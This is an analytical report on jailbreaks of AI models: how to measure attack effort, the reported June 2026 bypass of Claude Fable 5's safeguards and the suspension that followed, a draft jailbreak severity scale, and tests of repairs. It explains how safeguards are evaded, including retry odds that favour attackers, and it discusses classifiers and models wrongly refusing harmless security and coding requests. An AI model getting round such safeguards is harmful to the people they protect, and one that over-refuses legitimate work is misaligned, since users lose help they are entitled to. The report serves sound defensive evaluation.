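A figure such as six hours measures how long a skilled team searched before it first succeeded. It is a rough estimate of the effort needed to develop an attack, and a safeguard that takes the same team weeks to beat is probably stronger than one that takes an afternoon.

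The figure depends partly on the team's access. For GPT-5.6, AISI could see the exact wording of OpenAI's policy, the monitor's reasoning and the classifiers' verdicts as they came in. The thief who wants the hospital's records would probably need longer, because he would see none of this and OpenAI might ban his account while he was still experimenting. But if someone had already published a working jailbreak, he could copy it in minutes.

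The hours also don't account for what the team already knew. OpenAI prefers to work with the same private firms across several launches because they learn its policies and safeguards and refine their attacks. A few hours on the latest model may therefore depend on months of work on earlier ones.

Automation makes the number of expert hours harder to interpret. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If software does most of the searching, an attack that takes few expert hours may still use a large amount of computing. GPU-hours aren't a reliable substitute. OpenAI's figure of 200,000 GPU-hours for Astra covers one part of its automated testing and counts only the computing by the model under attack. That figure is lower than the one for GPT-5.6, but OpenAI's attacking models had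 also become more efficient, so the drop doesn't mean that OpenAI searched less thoroughly.

One success is also weak evidence of the average. Suppose the team is equally likely to succeed in every hour of searching, and the average search takes μ hours. The probability of success within *t* hours is then:

P(success within *t* hours) = 1 − e^(−*t*/μ)

A single success after six hours gives a 95% confidence interval for the mean time to success, μ, of about 1.6 to 237 hours. Several teams working independently on the same model would narrow that range considerably.

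The hours spent finding a jailbreak don't measure how much harm it could do. A team might spend a month finding one that gets the model to solve a homework exercise, or an hour finding one that gets the model to write new exploits for hospital software.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, one reported jailbreak led the US government to restrict two models. Developers and governments had no agreed way to judge how serious the jailbreak was.

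Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June and gave the less restricted Claude Mythos 5 to a small number of trusted partners. In the month before the launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards by moving staff from other teams.

The government then learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. On 12 June, it placed both models under export controls, which barred foreign nationals from using them, even inside the United States. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*. Because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, the company suspended both models for everyone.

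The government cited national security as its reason. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* reports two more specific causes: concern about Chinese access to Mythos and a call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter, organised by Facebook's former security chief Alex Stamos, asking the administration to reverse the decision.

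Over the next two weeks, Anthropic examined the evidence with the government and Amazon, and trained a new classifier to block the reported technique. On 26 June, the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* reports that these organisations operate and defend critical infrastructure. The government lifted the export controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

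Nearly everyone who described the jailbreak had a stake in the outcome.

| Claim | Who made it | Stake |
|---|---|---|
| Less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration | Anthropic | It wanted to sell the model again |
| The new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases | Anthropic | The same |
| CAISI's researchers agree that the old and new safeguards are "extraordinarily strong" | Anthropic, describing the view of a government body | The same |
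| The new classifier flags more harmless requests in routine coding and debugging | Anthropic | None in saying so, since it reflects badly on the product |
| National security required the restriction | The US government | It had to justify its own order |
| The restriction could weaken American cyber defence | The security leaders | Defenders in their field use such models |

Two outside experts partly supported Anthropic's account of the jailbreak. Stamos, who had spoken to technical staff involved in the dispute, told Axios that the findings didn't appear unique to Anthropic's models. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, had seen a copy of Amazon's report and wrote that it described prompts for defensive work and no mass exploitation. Not every expert in the dispute was independent of Anthropic, which had brought in a well-known bug hunter to assess Amazon's concerns.

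CAISI's opinion would carry more weight if CAISI had published it with the tests behind it. Infosecurity Magazine repeats the phrase "extraordinarily strong" but takes it from Anthropic, so its article isn't a second source. The Center for AI Safety mentions reports that officials told CAISI in early June to stop publishing its model evaluations. If the reports are correct, that instruction may explain why outsiders had only Anthropic's version.

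The Center for AI Safety also gives an argument for the government. Anthropic had decided that Mythos 5 was too dangerous for general release, and Fable 5 differed from it only in its safeguards. If people could easily get past those safeguards, Fable 5 could create much of the risk Anthropic had tried to avoid. The argument is sound, but it depends on what the jailbreak unlocked. Anthropic maintains that Amazon's technique reached only routine defensive work inside the safety margin, and that nobody had reported a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 by 30 June. On 12 June, the government probably couldn't be sure what else the technique could unlock.

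The open letter's supporters worried that if the government punished a company because its model could demonstrate a flaw, other companies might remove that ability, which defenders use to confirm and repair flaws. Moussouris argued that any fix would make the model less useful to defenders. Anthropic's admission about routine coding supports her argument, although the company didn't publish how much wrongful blocks increased.

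Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to its strongest models and their safeguards, notify officials of significant jailbreaks, and share fixes for officials to test. This might prevent another sudden suspension, because officials would already know how the safeguards had performed.

### Reporting programmes and a severity scale

When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform companies use to receive reports of security flaws and run bug bounties. Researchers can submit possible security jailbreaks of Fable 5 for Anthropic to review. Anthropic was also setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. OpenAI has a similar rapid-response programme.

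Outside researchers have less information than AISI, but they usually attack the product that ordinary customers use. They therefore avoid the problem AISI had with GPT-5.5, when it couldn't check the final configuration. An open programme will attract many reports of trivial bypasses, so the developer needs a consistent way to decide which to fix first.

Anthropic began drafting a scale for jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. In July, it published an early draft, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale (CJS), which scores a jailbreak on four axes.

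| Axis | What it measures | Scores low if | Scores high if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have | Other tools or weaker models can do the same | It produces expert-level work, or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack it works on | It works on a single vulnerability | It works across many |
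| Ease of weaponization | How much effort and skill with language models an attack requires once someone knows the technique | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

The rater adds the four scores, and the total places the jailbreak in one of five bands: None (CJS-0), Low (CJS-1), Medium (CJS-2), High (CJS-3) or Critical (CJS-4). Anthropic intends each band to be several times more serious than the one below it. If the capability gain is zero, the rater stops scoring and assigns CJS-0.

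Reviewers can raise the resulting level but not lower it. They might raise it if a narrow jailbreak revealed a critical new vulnerability in widely used software, if no fix were possible soon, or if combining the jailbreak with another made it much more dangerous.

Under this rule, a jailbreak that finds Log4Shell would have been serious in December 2021 but rates zero today, even if it is public and works every time. Other tools can now do the same thing, so the jailbreak no longer provides a capability gain.

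Amazon's finding would probably score low on capability gain for the same reason, if Anthropic's comparison with other models is right.

### What the scale leaves to judgement

The choice of test case matters a great deal because the rule ends scoring once a jailbreak gets a zero for capability gain. If a researcher tries a jailbreak only on Log4Shell, the demonstration shows no gain, and the rater stops before considering breadth. Yet the same jailbreak might have led the model to a flaw that no other tool can find. A careful rater would test it on harder tasks before giving a zero, but the draft doesn't specify how many or which ones.

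The rater also has to choose which tools to compare against. A rival model may find the same flaw only after someone bypasses its safeguards too. If the rater counts that model as widely available, each developer can point to the others' failures to argue that its own jailbreak adds little.

Adding the scores treats the axes as interchangeable. An expert-level jailbreak that only one trusted tester knows could get the same total as a public trick that gives slight help with many tasks. The first would become far more serious if the tester's notes leaked, so a developer would need to rate it again whenever its secrecy was in doubt.

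Reviewers can only raise the level, so a developer can't negotiate it down after adding up the scores, but the developer can still score the individual axes low. Anthropic hasn't reported whether independent raters would reach the same level for the same jailbreak. Several outside experts could test this by scoring a set of jailbreaks separately and comparing their results.

The scale also doesn't specify what should happen at each level. Anthropic commits to starting preliminary repairs immediately for the most severe class, such as a jailbreak attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks. Anthropic doesn't propose a level at which a government should restrict a model, which was the question in June.

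In September, OpenAI said it was working with industry partners on a shared rating system for jailbreaks, but it didn't name the CJS scale. For Astra, OpenAI rated severity by how much forbidden behaviour a jailbreak unlocked and how much of its ability the model kept. OpenAI didn't mention a comparison with other tools, although that comparison largely determines the rating on Anthropic's scale. The two companies could therefore rate the same jailbreak very differently.

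### Judging a repair

A developer has to test a repair on the reported jailbreak, on variants of it, and on harmless requests that resemble it. In a hypothetical example, two repairs perform equally well on the reported jailbreak.

| | Before repair | Narrow repair | Broad repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported jailbreak blocked | 5% | 99% | 99% |
| New variants blocked | 8% | 40% | 95% |
| Similar harmless requests blocked | 2% | 2.2% | 9% |

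The narrow repair mostly blocks only the reported jailbreak, so an attacker who changes it slightly will usually succeed. The broad repair stops most variants but blocks over four times as many harmless requests as before. A better repair would stop as many variants as the broad one while blocking as few harmless requests as the narrow one. The developer can confirm that a repair does this only by measuring both.

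Anthropic's figure of over 99% is of the kind in the first row. If 1% of attempts got through and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. Anthropic says that the answers in those cases may not contain enough detail to help an attacker, and a user who triggered 99 blocks would probably attract attention.

A long attack is harder to complete because many steps have to get past the safeguards. If a jailbreak worked 90% of the time at each step, it would complete 50 independent steps without a block only about 0.5% of the time. OpenAI uses similar reasoning to justify focusing on universal jailbreaks, which attackers don't have to redesign for each step. But an attacker who can retry a blocked step without losing their account would succeed much more often than this calculation suggests.

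To test variants fairly, the developer needs attacks that it didn't use to make the repair. For the fixed set of prompts on which Astra refused 91.5% of security requests, OpenAI took half from an attacking model that it had kept out of Astra's training data. In a second test, attackers adapted to the model's replies over several turns, and the model passed only if it resisted every attempt. Even then, the developer's choice of attacks affects the result. In November 2026, the UK AI Security Institute published a case study of how this choice can make tests of monitors misleading.

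Harmless requests are just as necessary in testing. On the same fixed set, GPT-6 Luna refused 87.5% of the security prompts, compared with 79.8% for GPT-6 Sol. OpenAI cautions that some of Luna's higher scores may reflect a general tendency to refuse, even when requests are legitimate. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's security safeguards block roughly ten times more "potentially harmful activity" than those of earlier models. Because that figure doesn't separate attackers from defenders, it doesn't show whether most of the extra blocks stopped attackers.

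To test a repair like the one to Fable 5, the developer could run the same few thousand ordinary coding requests before and after the change and have people check any that are newly blocked. It should run the test on the configuration customers will receive and let the person who reported the jailbreak try again.

When a jailbreak is serious, the developer may reasonably install a broad fix first and narrow it later. Until then, the model may refuse harmless requests, such as a hospital programmer's request for help debugging appointment software, so the developer should tell users what changed and set a date for reviewing the extra blocks.
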